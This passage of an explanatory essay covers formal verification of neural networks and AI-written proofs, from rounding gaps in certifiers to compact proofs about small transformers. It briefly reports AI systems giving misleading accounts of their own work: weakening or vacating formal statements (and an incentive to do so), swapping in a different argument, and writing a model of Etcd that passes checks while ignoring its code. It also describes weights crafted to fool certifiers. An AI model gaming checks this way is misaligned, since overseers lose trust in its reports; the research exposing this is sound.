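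A fixed order of operations makes the deployed network a single function, so interval arithmetic becomes practically sound if it follows the same order and rounding rules. A fixed order does not by itself prove anything about how the network behaves. Someone also has to find out the order, sometimes by running experiments on the software and hardware, and a new processor or library version may change it.

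Jia and Rinard suggest using networks that compute with integers instead of floating-point numbers. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as no intermediate sum becomes too large to store. But converting a network to integers changes the function it computes, so any proof has to be about the converted network.

### Accidents and attacks

How much the gap matters depends mostly on whether anyone has tried to exploit it. Murray tested a certifier that is formally verified and computes with exact fractions but ignores rounding in the network. It gave false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, approving an input when the running network labeled a nearby one differently. These certificates covered only changes of size 0.000002 or less, while people normally ask about changes of 0.14 to 0.3. At those normal sizes, a search around every certified test image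 found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors while leaving the exact network nearly unchanged. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 204 for the clothing classifier and at least 370 for the photograph classifier. A certifier that models only exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. The version that allows for rounding certified none of the altered networks' images at the normal sizes.

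Manino and colleagues provide further evidence about ordinary networks. They took 208 properties that competition verifiers had found to be violated, translated the networks into C, and reran the counterexamples. For all but two properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They tested only refutations, not proofs, but the result suggests that rounding seldom changes the answer by accident.

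For a 32-bit network from a trusted source, rounding is probably not the most likely reason for a guarantee to fail. A sensible precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example that an output stays below 1.49 when the limit is 1.5. This works if the rounding error is known to be at most 0.01. There is less reason to rely on this precaution in 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray found false certificates for changes as large as 0.009.

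Accepting a proof that ignores rounding would be unwise when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can choose the weights after studying both the verifier and the machine, much as someone attacking Lean can study two proof checkers. Szász and colleagues admit that their altered networks would be easy to spot by inspecting the weights, but they expect an attacker could hide the changes better.

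### What the proof is about

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, try to narrow the gap by defining a network once in Lean and using that definition to train it, run it and prove properties of it. This removes the translation between file formats, which is a common source of mismatches. But Lean's kernel cannot check proofs about the processor's own floating-point numbers, so they wrote a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean. The model is extremely slow, taking about 1,212 seconds for one stage of refining a small neural controller, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software.

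TorchLean can run networks faster on a graphics processor, using routines that nobody has proved correct. George and colleagues record a routine's agreement with the Lean definition as an assumption when it has been tested but not proved. A proof that the routine is correct for a given description of the processor could replace part of that assumption, but someone would still need evidence that the chip matches the description.

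A proof always covers a description of a system, and the claim that a running system matches that description is empirical. Tymoczko saw a different empirical element in the four-color theorem, where a faulty computer could have led mathematicians to accept a bad proof. That theorem is about maps, whereas a guarantee about a deployed network is about a machine, so someone could check every line of the proof by hand and still need to test the machine.

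Rounding is only one mismatch to test for. George and colleagues list more ordinary ones, such as software that pads image edges or prepares input data differently. Comparing the running system's outputs with those of the verified description on a few hundred inputs would catch many of these mistakes. It would be much less likely to catch a network built to behave differently only in rare conditions.

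## Proofs written by AI that nobody has read

A proof can describe a system accurately and still establish the wrong fact about it. Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale in 2026, when AI systems began writing formal proofs much faster than people could read them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. All of Mathlib, the work of more than 700 people, has 2.5 million lines (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). A month after Claude's proof, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45% of which included some Lean code.

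Nobody has read most of this code, and probably nobody will. How much that matters depends on whether the formal statements match what people meant, and on what they want a proof for.

### Checking the statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the blog Xena, where he set out a series of questions to ask about a Lean proof before believing it, especially if AI wrote it. He begins with whether the Lean statement matches the statement in ordinary language. One of his examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

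for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The claim that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, because Lean checks only that it is well-formed. But no proof of it would compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because no failed proof reveals them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Its creators gave an AI translator a deliberately false step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) The translator wrote the step in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic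 any claim about cases that never occur is true. Lean would therefore accept a proof that the answer is 51, or any other number.

The same thing can happen with a neural network. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the two-ReLU network stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, but enters the limits in the wrong order, so that x must be at least 1 and at most −1. No x meets both conditions, so a verifier would correctly report that no input breaks the property, and a verified checker would accept the certificate. They would do the same if the bound were −100 instead of 1.5. The engineer can easily guard against this by having the verifier find one input that meets both conditions before trying to prove anything.

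Unfaithful translations seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. They also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

A person can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but other statements are much longer. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions.

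The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file containing Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

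This argument has some merit, though it sounds circular. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof of it would compile. But the argument doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept it. Somebody still has to read the definitions, although looking for entries that are too broad is probably easier than checking every detail. The Kepler group avoided much of this work by writing a statement that needed few definitions.

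Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proved the main theorem in these cases. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

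Left to Solve is a website that invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems. News coverage in early December credited it with 2,616 solutions, but according to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), many of the proofs that passed the mechanical check answered the wrong question.

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat proof, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete his files, and tried to compile them. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he saw it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on that. The de Bruijn criterion is supposed to let any skeptic check a proof with a small program, but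 checking a proof this large also requires a very powerful computer.

Lean code can also compile without proving its statement. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing step, and users can add their own axioms, so a skeptic has to check for both. After that, the remaining worry is a bug in the kernel, which the verified kernels described earlier are meant to address.

### When Lean checks a different argument

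A valid Lean proof of a correct formal statement may still not support the accompanying written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks an AI system may be given. In the first, it looks for any Lean proof of a given statement, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, it translates the text itself, so that each definition, lemma and step in Lean corresponds to one on the page. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that it faithfully translates the text.

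Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is at least 0 when x is at least −1. The claim is true and Lean accepted a proof of it, but the written proof is still wrong.

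This happens because the system keeps revising its Lean code until it compiles, whether by repairing a mistake or by switching to an easier argument. If the written proof is wrong, the code can compile only by departing from it.

Their main example is OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the theorem, a solution can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean lemma requires the first m + 5.

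The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both arguments write the functions as sums of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, and with five they shrink like 1/|k|⁴. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so both arguments work, but the Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes the fifth derivative. Elsewhere, the paper cites a theorem from the literature to bound the effect of pressure, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact and gets a different bound.

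Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The mismatches therefore don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof, because the Lean code does not establish that estimate. OpenAI describes its code as formalizations of "the results" in the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but less so for the lemmas.

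One could translate the Lean proof back into English, but somebody would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They show that this is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator, but we can infer little from it about ordinary papers, and human translators presumably fail on the same cases.

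Proofs about networks mostly avoid this second kind of mismatch. A verifier such as Marabou produces its certificate directly, not from a written argument, so only the formal statement has to match the intended claim.

### Belief as a social process

People complained that nobody reads machine proofs long before these systems existed. In the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped that programmers would prove their programs correct, much as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that these computer scientists misunderstood why people believe theorems.

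De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that a mathematical proof convinces hardly anyone when it first appears. Other mathematicians read it, look for mistakes, simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own work, and they come to believe the theorem because it survives all this. The formal verification of a program, they said, is long and dull. Nobody reads it for pleasure, explains it to a colleague or builds on it, so it never goes through the process that makes mathematical proofs trustworthy.

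De Millo and colleagues also had practical objections. The specifications of real programs are complicated, and the programs keep changing. Even a small change can completely alter what a program does, so a proof about last month's version may be of little use for this month's.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to them in a letter to the editor the same year. He thought they had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions about verification. His main complaint was that they had contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with its most naive supporters, and left out everyone in between.

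Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the subject after OpenAI's release. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls the 722 papers "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They repeat that a theorem becomes believable only once people have criticized and absorbed it, and add that human attention is scarce, so a large number of unread proofs makes it harder to find the ones worth reading. They also distinguish posting a result from submitting it to the process by which mathematicians vet and digest new work.

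Their point about attention seems right, but their claim about belief is harder to defend than it was in 1979. Readers missed the mistake in Kempe's four-color proof for eleven years, and a formal proof settled the Kepler conjecture after referees had given up checking the original proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

People still have to examine the parts a checker can't judge. Buzzard trusts the definitions in Mathlib because human experts have carefully checked them. As far as he knows, the definitions of the sporadic groups in Axiom's statement haven't been checked this way. In effect, the social process now consists of vetting definitions and checkers rather than every line of every proof, and people could not do more than that for a proof with 13 million lines.

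Some mathematicians would still not be satisfied. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knows a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

### Understanding as the product

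Friedman's dissatisfaction has more to do with the purpose of mathematics than with error. The best-known account of that purpose is William Thurston's, quoted in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026): "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

Thurston had learned this partly from experience. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he recalled that early in his career he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, even though plenty of interesting work remained. He thought they left partly because he had published results without conveying how he thought about them. An AI system that solves hundreds of problems at once could have the same effect on many subjects.

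Bessis describes a smaller example from his own work. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but his claim to the result had removed the incentive to do so.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, explains why many mathematicians were unhappy about it. For most of history, people could prove a new theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true, so others could learn those ideas from the proof. Anyone with enough training could also check the proof without trusting someone else.

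Informal proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why they still establish their conclusions is that someone could, in principle, turn them into formal proofs, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider that ideal now that there are formal proofs nobody understands. They would keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share, and that give them some insight.

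Changing the definition of proof would not change much else. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems would hold without the "if", whether or not the AI's argument is called a proof. Calling the triumph empty is therefore an exaggeration. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. Thurston would have wanted to know why the hypothesis is true, and nobody can learn that from a proof they can't follow.

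Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, is less sympathetic. He worked on automated program understanding in the 1980s and regards the complaint as another case of raising the standard once a machine has met it. He also suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. If a proof uses a concept already in the library, the concept's definition doesn't count toward the proof's length. An AI system may write a needlessly long proof because it never introduces a definition that would let it say something once instead of a hundred times. In that case, a shorter and clearer version may exist, and a program could look for it.

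Some evidence suggests that AI proofs can be shortened. Hales reports that a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions had about 500,000 lines when the company Math Inc. announced it in March, and that pruning later reduced it to about 200,000. But a shorter proof is not always clearer. Marabou's shortened proofs, for example, are still lists of contradictions. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size. The Marabou case suggests that the way a proof is shortened matters, since finding a useful definition adds an idea and deleting unneeded steps does not.

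### Proof as assurance

Hales instead values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Most people who depend on a theorem never read its proof; they just need the theorem to be true. After his experience with the Kepler referees, Hales has more reason than most to doubt that human readers can provide that reliability.

Producing a reliable proof now takes far less time. The Kepler group needed about 20 work-years for its formal proof, and Claude wrote one 26 times as long in 11 days. Hales mentions a project launched in September that aims to put all known mathematics into formal code. If it succeeds, it will presumably uncover mistakes that readers and referees have missed.

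The case for assurance is even stronger for software. A mathematician may study a proof to learn a technique, but hardly anyone would look for deep insight in a proof that a file reader doesn't crash. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He thought it wouldn't matter if the system hallucinated, because the checker would reject any invalid proof and make the system try again. He also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that this was too optimistic. His main point still holds, because a better checker solves that problem without requiring a more honest AI system.

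The largest example so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also wrote the paper on compact proofs about neural networks. Anthropic undertook the project because it considers the usual defenses inadequate now that AI can easily find and exploit software bugs. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which Tolmach and Klaus illustrate with the specification and verification of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.

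The team started with existing fuzz tests, which run software on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. A fuzz test can show that a program survived the inputs it received. The team turned the tests into specifications stating that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the number of entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, at 239. The number of possible inputs to each one has more than 150 million digits.

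The proofs come to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

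These bugs are also evidence that the specifications constrain what the programs do. A statement as empty as the one about 3ˣ = 5 would have been provable for the buggy programs too. Because the specifications came from existing tests, Claude had less opportunity to choose a property weaker than the one people wanted.

The team proved facts about the compiled programs rather than the source code, so the proofs do not rely on the compiler being correct. Claude also did not have to write its own formal model of each program, meaning a description suitable for proofs, which is a step that can go badly wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of one part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

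Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that the trusted base is still large. It includes formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved about which system. A library that never crashes may still decompress a file into the wrong data. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result. Keles has more confidence in bug reports than in proofs, because anyone can reproduce a bug, whereas one mistake in a definition can invalidate a claim about every input. Marabou's counterexamples and certificates differ in the same way.

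Most of the objections from 1979 have weakened. Nobody will read the 180 million lines, but that isn't necessary. Programs still change constantly, but that matters less if an AI system can write a new proof for each version. The objection about complicated specifications is as strong as ever, and Anthropic's project avoided it by proving something simple.

### What a guarantee about a network is for

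Guarantees about networks are much closer to the no-crash proofs than to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An airline wants to know that its collision-avoidance network will never give dangerous advice. Mathematicians won't study and generalize a theorem about 13,000 particular weights, and mathematics would gain little if they did. For the airline's purpose, a proof with 53,000 vectors that no one understands is good enough if the checker is sound and the theorem states the right property.

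Getting the statement right is harder for neural networks than for software libraries. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every program, and nobody wants a program to crash. No equally useful property applies to all networks, and choosing one to prove about a language model is especially hard. Someone who knows how a network works can more easily notice that a property is trivial or leaves out a dangerous case. So even people who care only about assurance have a reason to want some understanding of the network, though it could come from studying the network and doesn't have to be part of the proof.

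Understanding a network may also be necessary to get a proof at all. When Claude proves that a library does not crash, it can probably use what the programmers left in the code, such as a check that an index is within range before the program reads from memory. The programmers had reasons to expect that the code would work, and the proof can follow those reasons. Nobody chose a trained network's weights for such reasons, so proving anything about them requires either working through an enormous number of cases or first finding out what the weights do.

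## Finding the largest of four numbers: proof size against understanding

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, worked out how the networks do it, and devised 102 kinds of proof that the networks are accurate. The longest kind runs a network on every possible input. The others replace more and more of that work with facts about the weights, which shows how much computation each fact saves and how much of the accuracy goes unproved as a result.

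Brute force was feasible for sequences of at most four numbers. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four, and training used 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the trained networks get 99.92% of all sequences right.

### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has one layer, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. Its main component is an attention head, which gives each of the four positions a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

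share of position i = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃) + exp(a₄))

Each score depends on the number at its position and on the last number in the sequence. Each position then contributes to 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, in proportion to its share of the attention. The last number also affects the output scores through a path that bypasses attention. The network's answer is the number with the highest output score.

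Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. This network is small enough that they can multiply its weights together into five tables and look at them. The first, a 64-by-64 table, gives the attention score for every pair of last number and attended number. A second table of the same size shows how much attending to each number adds to each output score, and a third describes the direct path. Two much smaller tables give the effects of position.

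In the first table, the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Since exp(1.24) is about 3.4, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. In the sequence 17, 52, 8, 31, 52 gets more than a hundred billion times as much attention as 31. If the two largest numbers are 52 and 51, 52 still gets about 77% of the attention they share.

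The second table shows copying, meaning that attending to a number raises that number's own output score more than any other, by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Position and the direct path have little effect. Gross and colleagues found all this in one network, then confirmed it with summary statistics for all 151.

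### A program and an argument about the program

Each theorem gives a lower bound, b, on a network's accuracy over all 16,777,216 sequences. To prove it, a program, C, computes a number from the weights of any network of this design, and a mathematical argument, Q, shows that for any weights this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. The complete proof consists of Q and a record of C running on the particular network, and b is the number that C outputs. Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem had a similar division.

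Q is short and covers every network, so the record of C makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers. Q is trivial because this count defines the accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, and Gross told Filan that it runs in a minute or a minute and a half. The bound is exact and averages 0.9992.

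To do less work, C has to ignore something, and Q has to show that ignoring it is safe. The method is related to ablation, a standard test of explanations. Researchers replace the parts of a network that an explanation treats as unimportant, perhaps with zeros or with values from a different input, and see whether the network still works. Success supports the explanation, but other replacement values might have broken the network. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with whichever possible values do the most damage. If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it gives the right answer for every real input in the group.

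Suppose attention and copying put the right answer 7 points ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the direct path cannot change this lead by more than 3. The lead is then at least 4, and C does not need to compute the direct path's effect for each last number. Searching for the worst values separately for every input would save no computation, so C groups the inputs and searches once per group.

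### The cubic proof

The cubic proof is named for the computation it requires, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here). When the input has four numbers, brute force requires computation that grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

The saving comes mainly from checking only sequences in which all the smaller numbers, apart from the last one, are the same. To see why this is enough, take one wrong answer and measure how far its output score is ahead of the right answer's. A negative lead means that the network prefers the right answer. This lead is an average over the positions, weighted by attention. Here is an invented example that leaves out the last number, where m is the largest number and x and y are smaller ones:

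| Number | Attention before dividing by the total | Contribution to the wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| m | 10 | −20 |
| x | 3 | +30 |
| y | 1 | +40 |

The leads for three sequences are then:

m, x, x: (−200 + 90 + 90) / 16 = −1.25

m, x, y: (−200 + 90 + 40) / 14 = −5

m, y, y: (−200 + 40 + 40) / 12 = −10

Gross and colleagues prove that the mixed sequence always falls between the other two, so a network that is correct on m, x, x and m, y, y must also be correct on m, x, y. A simpler argument would use only the fact that an average is never worse than its worst member. But the worst case would then give all the attention to y and none to m, and the proven accuracy would be 0%.

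C goes through every combination of largest number, last number, and how many of the other positions hold smaller numbers. For each combination, it tests the possible smaller numbers one at a time and counts how many pass. Suppose the largest number is 52, the last is 31, one other position holds 52, and the remaining two hold smaller numbers. If 50 of the 52 possible smaller numbers pass, the model is correct on every sequence of this kind built from those 50. The 52 tests therefore certify 3 × 50² = 7,500 of the 8,112 sequences.

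The order of the numbers matters slightly, because position has a small effect on attention. Q shows that the worst order must be one of two, and C assumes the worse of them. C also adds the worst effect that position could have on the output scores.

According to slides for a talk on this work, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, the cubic proof checks 1,048,576 cases, one sixteenth as many as brute force. Each case also takes much less computation, because C computes the five tables once and then looks up values. The total is about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and the average bound is 0.953.

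The estimate of 2⁴⁷ operations for brute force looks too high, because it implies about 8 million operations per sequence for a network with about 8,300 weights. An earlier version of the paper gave 2⁴⁰, or about 65,000 per sequence, which seems more realistic. Even at that lower figure, a brute-force proof limited to 2²⁵ operations could check only 512 sequences, enough to prove an accuracy of 0.003%.

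### The sub-cubic proofs

Gross told Filan how he looked for shorter proofs. He first set a limit on length, such as "at most quadratic in the vocabulary size", then went through the network part by part and tried to capture as much of the variation as the limit allowed. A quadratic limit rules out testing each smaller number separately for every pair of largest and last numbers.

The sub-cubic proofs instead treat all sufficiently small numbers together. If attention went entirely to some number other than the largest, it would typically put a wrong answer about 43 points ahead. But attention falls so quickly as the numbers get smaller that a number just below the largest shifts the scores toward a wrong answer by only about 13 points, a number 3 below by about 1.1, and a number 4 below by about 0.3. Copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, so once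 the other numbers are a few steps below the largest, their exact values hardly matter.

C therefore uses a table of gaps. For a gap of 4, it considers only sequences in which every number is either equal to the largest or at least 4 below it. It assumes that the smaller numbers draw as much attention and do as much harm as any allowed number could, even if no single number does both. If the network passes this test, C counts all those sequences as correct. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong, whatever the network does with them. Gaps of 1 to 5 are typical, and a gap of 5 everywhere would leave about 23% of all sequences uncertified.

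C also has to combine tables without looping over three numbers at once. Suppose the right answer's lead over a rival answer y is the sum of two parts:

lead = f(x, y) + g(y, z)

Here f is the part due to copying the largest number x, and g is the part due to the direct path from the last number z. The easy method is to find the smallest value of each part and add them. In this example, z changes g by at most 0.1 either way:

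| y | f | g | f plus the average of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4.1 to −3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 |

The smallest f is 0 and the smallest g is −4.1, so the easy method can prove only that the lead is at least −4.1, which would count as a failure. But f is smallest when y = 1 and g is smallest when y = 0, and y can't be both. The crude bound on the two-ReLU network had the same problem.

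The mean+diff trick, as Gross and colleagues call it, moves the average of g into f. For either value of y, f plus the average of g is 1. What remains of g is never below −0.1, so the lead is at least 0.9, which is the true minimum. C finds this bound without evaluating x, y and z together. The trick gives a valid bound for any f and g, but it helps only if g depends mostly on y, so someone has to know which variable each table varies with most. For networks that take five numbers, the trick raised the average sub-cubic bound from 0.405 to 0.705.

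For four numbers, the sub-cubic proof needs about 2²¹ (2 million) operations and gives an average bound of 0.702. It uses a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 percentage points lower.

For four numbers, nobody needs either proof, because brute force is cheap and exact. The advantage of the shorter proofs appears with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained new networks on these and applied the same proof strategies:

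| Numbers in the input | Brute force, estimated operations | Cubic, operations | Cubic, bound | Sub-cubic, operations | Sub-cubic, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 2²² | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 2²³ | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

Brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes. Testing random sequences would estimate the accuracy more closely, at about 99.5%, but it could not show that any large group of sequences is free of errors. The cubic proof can, because it counts a group only if the network gets every sequence in it right.

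### Why noise ruins the shortest proofs

Much of the remaining work goes into building the tables. The attention table, for example, is the product of four matrices, but a proof could skip the multiplication because we already know roughly what the product looks like. The table is close to rank one, so each entry is nearly a row factor times a column factor. The row factors are almost equal and the column factors rise steadily, which means the network attends more to larger numbers whatever the last number is. This main component is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so 128 numbers describe most of a table with 4,096 entries.

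A proof also needs a bound on what the approximation leaves out. Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into one or two main components and a remainder. Products that involve a main component take little compute to calculate exactly. That leaves the product of the four remainders, which look like random noise.

In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale (or 1.24, the figure given earlier, after the network divides by √32). The noise therefore has at most about a quarter of the effect of a difference of 1 between two numbers, so the network can easily tolerate it. But calculating the 1.85 bound requires multiplying the matrices, which the proof was supposed to avoid.

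Methods that use less computation must assume that the errors combine in the worst way. Suppose one entry of a product is the sum of 32 terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around √32 × 0.01, or 0.06. If nobody has shown that the signs are unrelated, the proof must allow for 0.32, which is between five and six times as much. Each further multiplication can widen the gap by the same factor, so after three multiplications the allowance could be about 180 times the typical size.

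The actual figures for the four remainders are less extreme but follow the same pattern. The last column of this table expresses each bound as the equivalent difference between two input numbers.

| How C bounds the noise | Bound | Equivalent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and assume the worst about the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the strengths of the four matrices' largest components | 43 | 6 |
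| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, C cannot rule out that noise cancels a difference of 13 between the largest number and another one. Every number is either equal to the largest or at least 14 below it in only about 40% of sequences, so the proven accuracy can be at most about 40%. Using methods that need moderately little compute for both the attention noise and the direct path gives an average bound of 0.601. Switching to the method that needs the least compute for the attention noise lowers the average bound for the same network to 0.281.

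Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. "Structureless" describes their knowledge of the noise, not a proven property of it. When they replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values from the same distribution, the result was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the noise has some structure. Errors tend to be greater for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this is because a larger maximum usually has more space below it, so training put less pressure on the model to remove errors there.

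This experiment also shows how much the worst-case assumption loosens the bound. Treating the errors as unrelated gives 1.31, much closer to the truth than 97 but too low to serve as a bound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical behavior, and other researchers have since made a heuristic estimate for the same kind of network.

Gross told Filan about two ways to keep the guarantee and change the network instead. The first is to train the network a little further so that noise with no function shrinks toward zero. This would not work for noise that is a side effect of something useful elsewhere in the network, so for that he suggested replacing arrangements that happen to work on average with systematic ones. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, but confirming this means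 checking every pair. Directions chosen by a rule could come with a short proof. Gross had not found any obstacle that looked fundamental, but he was speaking about theory. The networks in the paper have only one layer, and each added layer brings more multiplications that can compound errors.

### Does a shorter proof need more understanding?

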